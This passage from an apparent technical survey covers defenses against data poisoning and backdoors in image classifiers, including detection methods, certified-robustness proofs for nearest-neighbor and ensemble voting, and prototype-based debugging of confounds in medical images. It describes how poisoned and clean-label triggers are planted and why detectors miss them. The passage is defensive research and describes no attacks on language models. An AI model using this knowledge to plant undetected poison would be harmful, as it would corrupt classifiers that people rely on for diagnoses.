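Many defenses compare the suspect data with a reference set of verified clean images. The defenses that Han and colleagues list need between 100 and 10,000 of these images. If 50 of the hospital's 10,000 photographs are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, and inspectors will usually miss a clean-label one. In tests that Han and colleagues cite, a single poisoned image among 100 reference images made one detector perform worse than random guessing.

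SAGE, their own method, uses verified poisoned examples as well as clean ones. For each suspect image, it calculates

$$\hat g=\frac{\sum_{j}g_j\,e^{\tau s_j}}{\sum_{j}e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the cosine similarity to verified example *j*, and $g_j$ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The scale $\tau$ controls how strongly the nearest examples dominate. This is the softmax vote of a visual memory, with "poisoned" and "clean" as the labels. Han and colleagues trained the encoder on a separate data set, CIFAR-100, so the poison could not affect it.

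Against three attacks without a trigger on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting and discarded less than 2% of the training data. So at least 48% of the discarded images were poisoned, a much higher share than with the nearest-neighbor defense in its feature-collision test. Against four backdoor attacks, one rival defense reduced attack success more than SAGE did, but it discarded so much data that the final classifier's accuracy fell below 50%. A handful of verified poisoned examples helped substantially, and an auditor who has traced one incident may already have them.

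| Method | What the auditor must supply | Encoder in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deep nearest neighbors | A *k* more than twice the number of poisoned examples | Trained on clean data |
| Activation clustering | A limit on the poisoned share, or time to retrain without each suspect cluster | Trained on the poisoned data |
| Spectral signatures | An upper limit on the number of poisoned examples | Trained on the poisoned data |
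| Tracing votes or gradients | A known wrong prediction | That of the classifier in use |
| SAGE | A few verified examples, both clean and poisoned | Trained on separate data |

### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no detector can work without some assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these images became more likely to classify other animals as cats when they wore hats. But a dataset could contain cats in hats without any attack. Tennis balls already act as a trigger in the original ImageNet, because adding one to another image can make a classifier label it "tennis ball". The images and labels alone may therefore not be enough to distinguish a planted cue from one that was already there. *On the (In)feasibility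 of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) gives a formal argument for a similar conclusion, that under very general conditions no detector can work against every possible backdoor.

Chen and colleagues expected attackers to struggle to make poisoned examples with ordinary-looking activations, since attackers don't control how the network is trained. Khaddaj and colleagues point to later attacks that succeeded. They instead rely on an assumption tied to the damage, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is $g(k+1)-g(k)$, where $g(k)$ is a network's average output on images with that feature when *k* training images contain it. To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each experiment, then removed the images that appeared to share the strongest feature. The table gives accuracy on test images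 with the trigger added. Without a trigger, the undefended networks reached about 87%.

| Attack and poisoned share of all images | No defense | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

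Activation clustering and spectral signatures did far worse on wrong labels here than in their original tests, so a detection rate from one attack is a poor guide to the rate for another. The strongest-feature method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points, and its assumption can also fail. When 5% of the images were poisoned, half of the data contained so many copies of the trigger that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues had to train on smaller subsets to detect it. In the hospital, the method might also flag the photographs with rulers, because rulers are a strong feature even though they are not an attack.

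The auditor can check photographs against evidence from outside the data set, such as the camera's original files. If the original shows a lesion without a blue square, somebody added the square later. She may also want to find natural triggers, since they cause wrong diagnoses too. Huang and colleagues found an unintentional backdoor in a public image collection that had passed into a popular CLIP model. The repair still depends on which kind of trigger she finds, because she can delete 50 tampered photographs with little loss, but not the hundreds of photographs of genuine cancers that show a ruler. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) addresses poison that no detector finds, using the fact that each poisoned example can corrupt at most one vote among the neighbors.

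## Proving how much undetected poison a nearest-neighbor classifier can withstand

Jia and colleagues analyze a plurality vote among the *k* nearest neighbors, in which every vote counts equally. Suppose label *a* wins with $s_a$ votes and label *b* comes second with $s_b$. If an attacker deletes a neighbor, the next-nearest example takes its place. Inserting an example close to the test image pushes out the farthest neighbor, and altering an example replaces at most one neighbor. Each changed example therefore replaces at most one of the *k* voters. In the worst case, *a* loses a vote and *b* gains one, which narrows the lead by two.

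After *e* changes, *a* has at least $s_a-e$ votes and *b* at most $s_b+e$. Label *a* still wins if $s_a-s_b-2e$ is positive, or if it is zero and the tie rule favors *a*. The largest number of changes for which this holds is

$$e^*=\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b+t}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

where *t* is 1 if ties go to *a* and 0 if they go to *b*, and the brackets mean rounding up. This number is the prediction's certified radius, the number of training examples an attacker can change with a proof that the prediction stays the same.

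Suppose *k* is 5,000, the winning label has 3,200 votes, the runner-up has 1,100, and other labels share the remaining 700. After 1,049 changes, the winner still leads, at worst by 2,151 to 2,149. One more change can tie them at 2,150. The radius is therefore 1,050 if ties go to the winner and 1,049 if they don't.

The proof also needs a fixed rule for choosing between training examples at the same distance, because a random choice could change the neighbors without any poisoning. Jia and colleagues suggest ranking tied examples by a hash, a number computed from each example's own features and label, so that poisoned examples can't affect how two clean ones rank.

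The formula doesn't apply to weighted votes. Under the rank voting that worked best in the visual memory, if the nearest 11 of 100 neighbors were poisoned, they would hold 50.1% of the weight and could outvote the other 89 even if those all agreed. Under plurality voting, an attacker would need at least 50 poisoned images. A builder who wants strong guarantees may therefore have to give up the more accurate voting rule.

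### What the guarantee covers

An auditor usually has only the possibly poisoned collection, so she can't count the votes that the clean one would give. She doesn't need to, because Jia and colleagues measure the difference between a clean set *D* and a poisoned set *D*\* by

$$S(D,D^*)=\max\{|D|,|D^*|\}-|D\cap D^*|$$

where the vertical bars give the number of examples. Altering 50 of the hospital's 10,000 photographs gives 10,000 − 9,950 = 50, and adding 50 new ones gives 10,050 − 10,000 = 50. Swapping the two sets leaves the result the same, so the proof works in both directions. If the radius calculated from the collection in hand is at least as large as the number of changes the attacker made, the clean collection would have given the same answer.

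Suppose a new melanoma has a blue square, *k* is 200, and its neighbors are the 50 poisoned photographs labeled "benign" and 150 genuine malignant ones. If ties go to "malignant", the radius is 50, so the 50 poisoned photographs cannot have changed this diagnosis. With *k* = 90, the classifier would wrongly answer "benign" by 50 votes to 40, with a radius of only 4. An answer that poison has changed always has a radius smaller than the number of changes, so the auditor can sort diagnoses by radius and have a doctor recheck those with the smallest radii.

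The guaranteed answer can still be wrong. If the clean photographs contain a batch of wrong labels, or rulers mislead the classifier, the clean memory gives the same wrong answer, possibly with a large radius. The proof also compares two memories on the same test image, including any trigger in it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that such defenses stop backdoors only if the trigger would not fool a classifier trained on clean data.

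Deleting the poison that a detector finds can reduce the number of changes the proof has to cover, depending on what she wants to prove. Suppose she deletes 45 of the 50 tampered photographs and misses five. A radius of 5 is enough to prove that the remaining five don't affect an answer. To prove that the answer is the same as the untampered collection would give, she still needs a radius of 50, because the memory also lacks the originals of the 45 deleted photographs. Restoring those originals from the camera files would reduce this to 5.

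She also has to know how many changes to allow for. She can't learn this from the votes, but access records may help. If one outside clinic uploaded 300 photographs and nobody else could have tampered with the collection, 300 is a safe upper limit.

### Certifying several images together

Certified accuracy, a guarantee for a whole test set, is the lowest accuracy that an attacker could cause by changing at most *e* training examples. The simplest way to bound it, which Jia and colleagues call individual certification, is to count the test images that the classifier gets right with a radius of at least *e*. This assumes that the attacker can make the best possible changes against every test image at once, although changes that flip one answer may have little effect on another.

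Joint certification takes this into account. It works for radius neighbors, a rule under which every training example within a distance *r* of the test image votes. The number of votes therefore varies between test images, and an inserted example can add a vote without removing another.

Consider a group of correctly classified test images that all have different predicted labels. In the worst case, *e* new examples give every runner-up *e* extra votes. But each deleted example has only one label, so it can take a vote away from the winner for only one image in the group. To flip image *i*, whose winning label leads by $g_i$ votes, the attacker must remove at least $g_i-e+t_i$ of the winner's votes, where $t_i$ is the tie term. He can flip a set *F* of images only if

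$$\sum_{i\in F}\max(g_i-e+t_i,\,0)\le e$$

Suppose an attacker can change 100 examples, and three images labeled cat, dog and frog have leads of 150, 160 and 170 votes. If ties go against the winners, changing the three answers takes 50, 60 and 70 removals respectively. The attacker could change any one answer, so certifying each image individually guarantees none of them. But changing two would take at least 110 removals, more than the 100 changes allow, so joint certification proves that at least two of the three answers stay correct.

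This argument fails for *k* nearest neighbors because each inserted example pushes out another, which may have voted for the winner. The same insertion could then take votes from the winners of many test images.

Joint certification doesn't identify which two of the three answers are safe, so it can't support a particular diagnosis. It would also help the hospital less than it helps a classifier of ten kinds of objects, because with two labels each group can contain only two images. The result also depends on how the images are grouped. Jia and colleagues leave out images that are already certified individually and those that couldn't be certified in any group, then group the rest, starting with the images that have the largest leads.

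### Bagging and deep partition aggregation

Ordinary neural networks have no built-in vote, but engineers can create one by training many networks on small parts of the data. In bagging, each network trains on a random sample. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves a guarantee for bagging that holds for any training algorithm. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the certified accuracy was 91.1% with 100 training examples changed.

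One changed example can enter several samples and corrupt several voters. If each voter is trained on 20 of the 60,000 images and the attacker changes 1,000, about 29% of the voters will have at least one changed image in their samples. The certificate is also statistical, because a limited number of trained networks can only estimate the vote over all possible samples.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, removed the randomness. A hash of each training example's contents assigns it to one of several partitions that don't overlap. A separate network trains on each partition, and the networks vote. Since the hash depends only on the example itself, inserting one image can't move the others. Levine and Feizi also sort the images in each partition and fix the random seed, so that the same images always produce the same network. If $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the votes for the winner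 and the runner-up, the answer stays the same for up to

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-n_b-u}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions and deletions in total, where *u* is 1 if ties go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

An altered image counts twice because it amounts to a deletion and an insertion. In their image tests, Levine and Feizi hashed each image by summing its pixel values. If the attacker brightens a few pixels, the image can move from partition 12 to partition 80. The network for partition 12 then lacks the original, the network for partition 80 trains on the altered copy, and both votes may change. In a nearest-neighbor vote, the same alteration changes only one vote. If the attacker only inserts examples, each one can corrupt one vote under either method.

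With this method, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST but only nine on CIFAR-10. Their variant for attackers who change only labels assigns images to partitions without using the labels, so a flipped label affects only one network's vote. Each network can also learn from all the images, although it gets labels only for its own partition. This variant certified half of the test images against more than 600 flipped labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

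Later work strengthened the voting schemes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculated how many predictions an attacker could change at once under bagging, and used a hash to limit how many voters each example reaches. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger guarantees by reusing every example in several voters in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both this method and deep partition aggregation come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided the voters use an algorithm that learns from as few examples as possible.

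*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes voting over partitions or random samples as still the most popular approach. Its method adds random noise to the sampled features and labels and to the test image. This can certify robustness against an attacker who makes limited changes to some training images and adds a faint trigger to the test image.

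### How nearest neighbors compare, and what a large *k* costs

Jia and colleagues compared radius neighbors, bagging and deep partition aggregation after adjusting their settings to give similar accuracy without an attack. On MNIST, each bagging voter was trained on 20 images, and deep partition aggregation had 2,500 voters with about 24 images each. When an attacker could change 1,000 training images, radius neighbors' certified accuracy was 22.9 points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than deep partition aggregation's.

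With 2,500 voters, deep partition aggregation can tolerate at most 1,250 corrupted voters, or 625 altered images. It can't certify anything at 1,000 altered images, so 40.8% appears to be the entire certified accuracy of radius neighbors, and bagging's would be about 18%. These are proven minimums, and a real attack might do much less damage. Joint certification contributed 15.1 points, without which radius neighbors would have led bagging by about 8 points.

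A large radius requires a large *k*. The radius can't exceed half of *k* even if all the neighbors agree, so ten neighbors can withstand at most five changes. Jia and colleagues used *k* = 5,000 and found that a larger *k* lowers accuracy when there is no attack but makes certified accuracy fall more slowly as the number of poisoned examples grows. In the visual memory, going from 10 to 100 neighbors likewise lowered plurality-vote accuracy by 1.8 points but raised the largest possible radius from 5 to 50.

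Rare labels further limit the choice of *k*, and the hospital has only 1,000 malignant photographs. At *k* = 1,000, a malignant diagnosis could have a radius of up to 500 if all of them were among the neighbors. At *k* = 1,500, at least 500 neighbors would be benign, so the radius could be at most 250. At *k* = 2,000, "malignant" could at best tie with "benign". The hospital's doctors would have to decide how many missed melanomas they would accept in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen.

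### Exact answers

If the vote formula gives a radius of 40, an attacker with 50 changes may or may not be able to flip the answer. Li, Wang and Wang (2023) try to settle such cases in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*. They assume the attacker has inserted up to *n* examples, and check whether removing any *n* or fewer examples from the collection would change the answer. Testing every subset would take far too long, so they begin with a quick check. They take the *k* + *n* nearest neighbors, remove *n* with the winning label, and see whether that label still wins.

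Suppose *k* is 20 and *n* is 10. Of the 20 nearest lesions, 18 are malignant and two are benign, so the vote formula gives a radius of at most 8. But if eight of the next ten are also malignant, removing ten malignant lesions from the nearest 30 leaves 16 malignant and four benign, and the answer is safe. The formula assumes the worst possible replacements, whereas this check uses the examples that would actually replace the removed ones.

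If the quick check fails, the program searches for a subset whose removal changes the answer. It first finds the smallest number of nearby examples such a subset must contain, then skips subsets with fewer. If it finds one that changes the answer, it returns that subset as proof that the answer is not robust. The auditor can inspect those photographs first, although they may all be genuine.

The table shows the results of Li and colleagues. The next-to-last column gives the share of test inputs that the vote formula left undecided.

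| Data | Allowed insertions *n* | Proved robust | Proved not robust | Undecided | Undecided by the vote formula | Seconds per test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (small images) | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 19 |
| Letter (printed letters) | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| MNIST | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 38.1% | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 558 |

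On CIFAR-10, most of the undecided answers were vulnerable. For 64% of the test images, removing at most 150 of about 50,000 training images would change the answer. These tests represented each image with only 288 numbers, and better features would probably have produced clearer majorities.

Li and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier proof. Engineers often choose *k* by cross-validation, which means classifying one part of the training data with the rest and keeping the *k* that gives the fewest mistakes. Poisoned examples far from the test image can then change *k*, and so change how many neighbors vote on every image. Li and colleagues check every value *k* might take. An auditor who uses the vote formula should fix *k* without using the suspect data.

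For most other classifiers, exact answers are hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The paper calculates a lower and an upper bound instead. For networks trained in the usual way, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. Each training step widens these limits to include anything the attacker's changes could have caused. If no weights within the final limits change a prediction, that prediction is safe. Errors in the limits build up from step to step, so the limits can become too wide to prove anything.

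Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found exact answers for attackers who only flip labels. They used the fact that very wide networks behave like kernel machines. With strong enough regularization, one such machine gives every training example the same coefficient, whatever the labels are. For two labels, written as +1 and −1, its prediction for a test image *t* is the sign of

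$$\sum_i y_i\,Q(t,i)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example *i* and *Q* measures its similarity to *t*. This is a weighted vote over the whole training set. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so the best attack flips the largest terms in favor of the prediction until they add up to more than half the total. If the terms are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −3, the total is 12. Flipping the 5 leaves 2, while flipping the 5 and the 4 leaves −6. The exact radius is one flip. The same calculation works for a two-label visual memory with rank or softmax voting, because flipping a label doesn't change the distances.

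Mohgaonkar and colleagues then applied exact radii to partitioned ensembles. It may take many wrong labels to change the answer of a voter trained on 5,000 images, but Levine and Feizi's guarantee assumes that one is enough, so it can certify ten voters against at most five flips. With exact radii, ten partitions on CIFAR-10 withstood a median of 219 flips across the correctly classified test images, compared with 173 for 1,000 partitions. On MNIST, 12 partitions withstood 356 flips and 1,200 withstood 82. An undivided model still had some certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

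These results weaken the case for dividing the data into hundreds of parts, at least when the attacker can only change labels. The proofs are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they assume that the images and the features computed from them are trustworthy.

### The assumption of a clean encoder

In a nearest-neighbor classifier, a poisoned example can change only one vote if it can't alter the features of any other image. An encoder trained on the poisoned collection breaks this condition, because a single poisoned example could slightly shift every feature vector and, in principle, replace all the neighbors of a test image. The radius would then no longer be guaranteed, even though the vote formula would still return one.

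For this reason, Jia and colleagues avoided learned features in their main tests. They used histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of edges in each small region of an image. A fixed formula computes these features, so they have no training data to poison. Earlier tests of bagging had used a pretrained network.

This caution greatly lowers certified accuracy on harder images. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned examples, replacing the hand-made features with CLIP's raised the certified accuracy of *k* nearest neighbors by 43.0 points. Jia and colleagues state that they assumed CLIP was clean. Its makers trained it on 400 million captioned images. Such an assumption can fail, since Huang and colleagues found an unintentional backdoor in a popular CLIP model. Sosnin and colleagues likewise warn that an attacker may tamper with pretraining data.

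The general form of deep partition aggregation doesn't need this assumption, because each voter trains its whole network on its own partition. But with so little data, each voter learns poor features, which helps explain why the method could certify only nine insertions for half of the CIFAR-10 images. The version for flipped labels can safely learn features from all the images, since it assumes that the attacker can't change the images themselves.

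Other shared settings can also invalidate the one-vote argument. In soft pruning, one poisoned photograph can change the weights of many clean ones, and in Wilson editing it can get clean ones deleted. An auditor who repeats such a step whenever the data change has to include it in the proof or calculate the radius from the unpruned memory.

She could guard against one bad encoder by building three memories with encoders trained on unrelated data. If all three give the same label, each with a radius at least as large as the number of poisoned photographs, the majority answer holds even if an attacker controls one encoder, because the other two memories would still give that label. She then needs to assume only that no more than one of the three encoders is compromised, which is a weaker assumption than trusting a particular encoder.

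## Finding confounded data, and how well people spot bad examples

Neither a neighbor test nor a large certified radius can reveal a confound, because the labels are correct and the neighbors' labels match. Suppose the hospital's encoder weights rulers so heavily that nearly all the nearest neighbors of a photograph with a ruler also show rulers. Of the 690 photographs with rulers, 600 are malignant, so about 22 of every 25 neighbors are malignant, and the test passes the 600 malignant photographs but flags the 90 benign ones. It also flags the 400 malignant photographs without rulers, because only about one in 25 of their neighbors is malignant. All 490 flagged photographs are correctly labeled, and they are the only ones in the collection that break the link between rulers and cancer. If the auditor deletes them, every remaining photograph with a ruler will be malignant and every one without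 a ruler will be benign.

An auditor who already suspects that rulers are a confounder can count how often they appear with each label, or photograph the same lesions with and without a ruler and compare the classifier's diagnoses. It is harder to think of rulers in the first place, and the auditor also has to know that they are irrelevant. Irregular borders also correlate with malignancy, and label counts can't show that the disease causes them while rulers are in the photos because of doctors' habits.

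### Debugging through prototypes

An auditor can read through the prototypes of a part-prototype network and look for irrelevant ones. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, built a correction procedure on this, called ProtoPDebug. For each prototype, the program retrieves the five or ten training images that activate it most and highlights the region responsible. A person marks the regions that show something irrelevant, such as a patch of sky. The program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation, computes its features, and adds them to a list of forbidden patterns. The person can forbid a pattern for one class or for all of them, since snow may help to recognize winter scenes but shouldn't help to tell wolves from dogs. She can also put good patterns on a second list. Training then resumes with two extra terms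 in the loss:

$$\ell(\theta)+\frac{\lambda_f}{v}\sum_{y}\max_{p\in\mathcal P^y,\;q\in\mathcal F_y}\mathrm{act}(p,q)-\frac{\lambda_r}{v}\sum_{y}\min_{p\in\mathcal P^y,\;q\in\mathcal V_y}\mathrm{act}(p,q)$$

$$\mathrm{act}(p,q)=\log\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2+1}{\lVert p-q\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\ell(\theta)$ is the network's usual loss, *v* is the number of classes, and $\mathcal P^y$, $\mathcal F_y$ and $\mathcal V_y$ are the prototypes, forbidden patterns and approved patterns of class *y*. The activation is high when a prototype's features are close to those of a pattern, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps it finite. The first extra term penalizes the strongest response to a forbidden pattern in each class. The second rewards the network for raising the weakest response to an approved pattern, so that it keeps good patterns while losing bad ones. The constants $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$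 weight the two terms. After retraining, the person inspects the new prototypes and repeats the process until she finds nothing to forbid.

The first test used five species from CUB200, a collection of bird photographs with about 40 training images per species. Bontempelli and colleagues pasted colored squares into the training images of three species, with a different color for each, and left the test images unaltered. ProtoPDebug needed only one forbidden cut-out of each square to match a network trained on clean images. A rival method, IAIA-BL, performed worse than that even with a mask of the relevant pixels for every training image.

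*Concept-level Debugging* (2022), a revised version of the paper, used feedback from laypeople. It tested the five species for which the background misled ProtoPNet most, so the gains are probably larger than for typical species. In each round, ten new participants judged whether a highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only background, and the program forbade a patch if at least eight of them answered "background". Participants took six seconds per image on average and agreed 96% of the time. With ten prototypes and five images for each, a round would have taken each person about five minutes.

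After two rounds of corrections, the participants accepted all the prototypes. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from 0.56 to 0.69. It rose by 0.26 for two species, but by only 0.01 for another. The training images still contained every confound, so the network could replace a forbidden cue with another. After the first round of corrections, it began to use the sea as a cue for one species.

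Bontempelli and colleagues also corrected a network that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They trained it on 250 positive and 7,390 negative images and tested it on images from other collections, where marks specific to the training images were unlikely to help. This time people in their laboratory gave the feedback, and F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over four rounds. The corrected network was still poor if that score refers to the positive class, as is usual with two labels, because a classifier that called every X-ray positive would reach 0.51.

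### Switching off prototypes in medical classifiers

The part-prototype network PIP-Net scores each label by adding points for the prototypes it detects in an image. If it detects no relevant prototype, all the scores are zero and it gives no diagnosis. As with ProtoQuant, an auditor can switch off a prototype by setting its weights to zero. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues tried this on ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. Colored calibration patches appear in half of its benign images and none of its malignant ones.

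They trained the network on 2,192 malignant and 16,998 benign images. To find the prototypes that responded to the colored patches, they used existing masks that show where the patches are. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where the network detected it overlapped a mask. They switched off all 43 patch-related prototypes.

| Test images | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit |
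|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with a colored patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

Before the edit, pasting a patch into the 361 malignant test images cut the number the network recognized from 242 to 33. After the edit, it recognized 237 with a patch and 250 without one. The small remaining effect could come from other prototypes that respond to the patches, or from patches that cover part of a lesion. The confounded network was slightly more accurate than the corrected one on the full test set, so choosing between them by test accuracy would have favored the confounded network.

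Nauta and colleagues knew about the colored patches from earlier research, but they discovered a confound in hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital group by looking through the prototypes. Of the 42 prototypes that counted as evidence for a fracture, 20 responded only to a view that the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Such patients are much more likely to have a broken hip. With these 20 prototypes turned off, the network gave no diagnosis for about half of the images with that view. It had relied on the view alone for these images and would need further training to recognize the fractures in them.

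Looking through prototypes also uncovered other kinds of bad data. One prototype responded to casts and splints on ankles, which revealed follow-up X-rays that should not have been in the collection. Another led to a hand X-ray mislabeled "normal" although it showed metal hardware.

These results depend on the network learning useful prototypes. In *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), PIP-Net failed to learn usable predictions for most labels on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays that often show several findings at once. One suggested reason is that training makes the labels compete, as if each image could have only one. Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback* that nobody had yet built an interface to connect models like PIP-Net with clinical work.

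### Removing prototypes without losing accuracy

Setting a prototype's weights to zero can lower accuracy, because training fitted the other weights together with the deleted ones. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, developed a method called Proto-RSet that adjusts the other weights within seconds. It freezes the encoder and the prototypes and describes all the last-layer weights *w* that keep the training loss below a chosen limit *L*:

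$$\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)\le L-\ell(w^*)$$

Here $w^*$ are the best weights, $\ell(w^*)$ is their loss, and *H* is the Hessian of the loss at those weights. The acceptable weights form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in many dimensions. To remove prototype *j*, the program keeps only the slice of the ellipsoid where $w_j=0$ and chooses new weights from it. If no such slice exists, the program warns the user that removing the prototype would lower accuracy too much.

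Donnelly and colleagues tested the method with 31 people recruited online. The researchers pasted colored squares into the training images of 100 bird species, a different color for each, and trained a ProtoPNet on the result. They asked participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a colored square. On average, participants removed 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes. The researchers then applied four methods to each person's choices. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

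| Method | Minutes of computation | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Last layer retrained with a penalty on the removed prototypes | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

No method reliably raised accuracy, so the experiment shows that Proto-RSet does little harm, but not that it corrects wrong predictions. The participants all inspected the same network with the same instructions, yet the number of prototypes they removed varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 44.6. Some must have overlooked many confounded prototypes or removed many sound ones.

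In a second test, Donnelly and colleagues themselves edited a network trained on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. Ten of its 21 prototypes either did not represent the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. They then removed the tenth despite a warning from Proto-RSet, and accuracy fell to 57.9%.

In the hospital, the same warning might appear for a ruler prototype, because rulers predict the label in the training photographs. Accuracy would also fall on test photographs from the same collection. The auditor can learn from the warning that the classifier depends on a pattern, but a doctor still has to decide whether it should.

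### Confirming a suspected defect and discovering an unknown one

In both experiments with laypeople, the instructions described the defect, so participants had to confirm that a patch showed only background or that a prototype focused on a colored square. An auditor who takes over an unfamiliar classifier has no such description and must discover what is wrong.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared the two tasks. They trained networks to recognize dog breeds, some on images with a planted cue. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a network for use. They told one randomly chosen group about possible irrelevant cues, but not the other.

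Some participants saw only the network's predictions. Others also saw one of three explanations: a heat map of important pixels (SmoothGrad), scores for how much chosen concepts affect a label (TCAV), or the training images that an influence function ranked highest. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Confounded network, not told | Confounded network, told |
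|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who didn't know about the cues, explanations lowered the rating of confounded networks only to 3, the middle of the scale. People who saw influential training images gave sound and confounded networks the same median rating, whether or not they knew about the cues. Only people who knew about the cues and saw concept scores rejected the confounded networks. Concept scores are limited to the concepts that somebody has thought to test.

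Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations by computer, on dog photographs and on X-rays of hands and knees. Heat maps often highlighted a tag in the image even when the network did not rely on it, so an auditor could raise a false alarm. A blurred background was hard to detect with heat maps or concept scores, even for someone who knew about it. In 2020, Adebayo and other colleagues had found that some heat maps and influence rankings could reveal irrelevant cues, but they knew the cue in advance.

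*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective even when the cue is unknown. It evaluates the explanations themselves, using a measure that applies to every type of explanation. But a person may not notice a difference between explanations of a sound network and a confounded one, or may not know what the difference means.

There is therefore much stronger evidence that people can confirm a confound than that they can discover one. People can quickly recognize a visible cue once somebody has described it. The evidence for discovery is mainly cases such as the emergency-room view of the hip, a confound that researchers found in data they knew well. Such cases can't show how many other confounds the researchers missed.

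Prototypes may still be better than heat maps for discovering confounders. A heat map can reveal a ruler only if the auditor chooses a photograph that shows one, while a list of prototypes summarizes the whole training set. For the skin-lesion photographs, PIP-Net's list had 119 entries, few enough for a person to read. Neither Bontempelli and colleagues nor Donnelly and colleagues tested this advantage on laypeople who didn't know what to look for. The list may also miss a cue that affects the whole picture, such as blur or the color balance of one camera.

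Software can help by proposing cues for people to check. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, look for sounds that recur in the explanations for a label. In tests on recordings with and without a confound, their method revealed, for example, that a classifier used laughter to predict applause. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a language model batches of training texts without their labels and asks it for surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. The language model also writes each pattern as a test that a program can run on any text to count how often the pattern appears. For photographs, an auditor could ask a model that reads images to list recurring objects, then count each object by label. A doctor would still need to judge which objects are irrelevant.

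### Mistakes that auditors make

*HIVE* (2021) tested four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations gave people confidence even in wrong predictions, and people couldn't use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and couldn't see how strongly each prototype responded, although the classifiers use that information. An auditor who sees the full calculation may do better.

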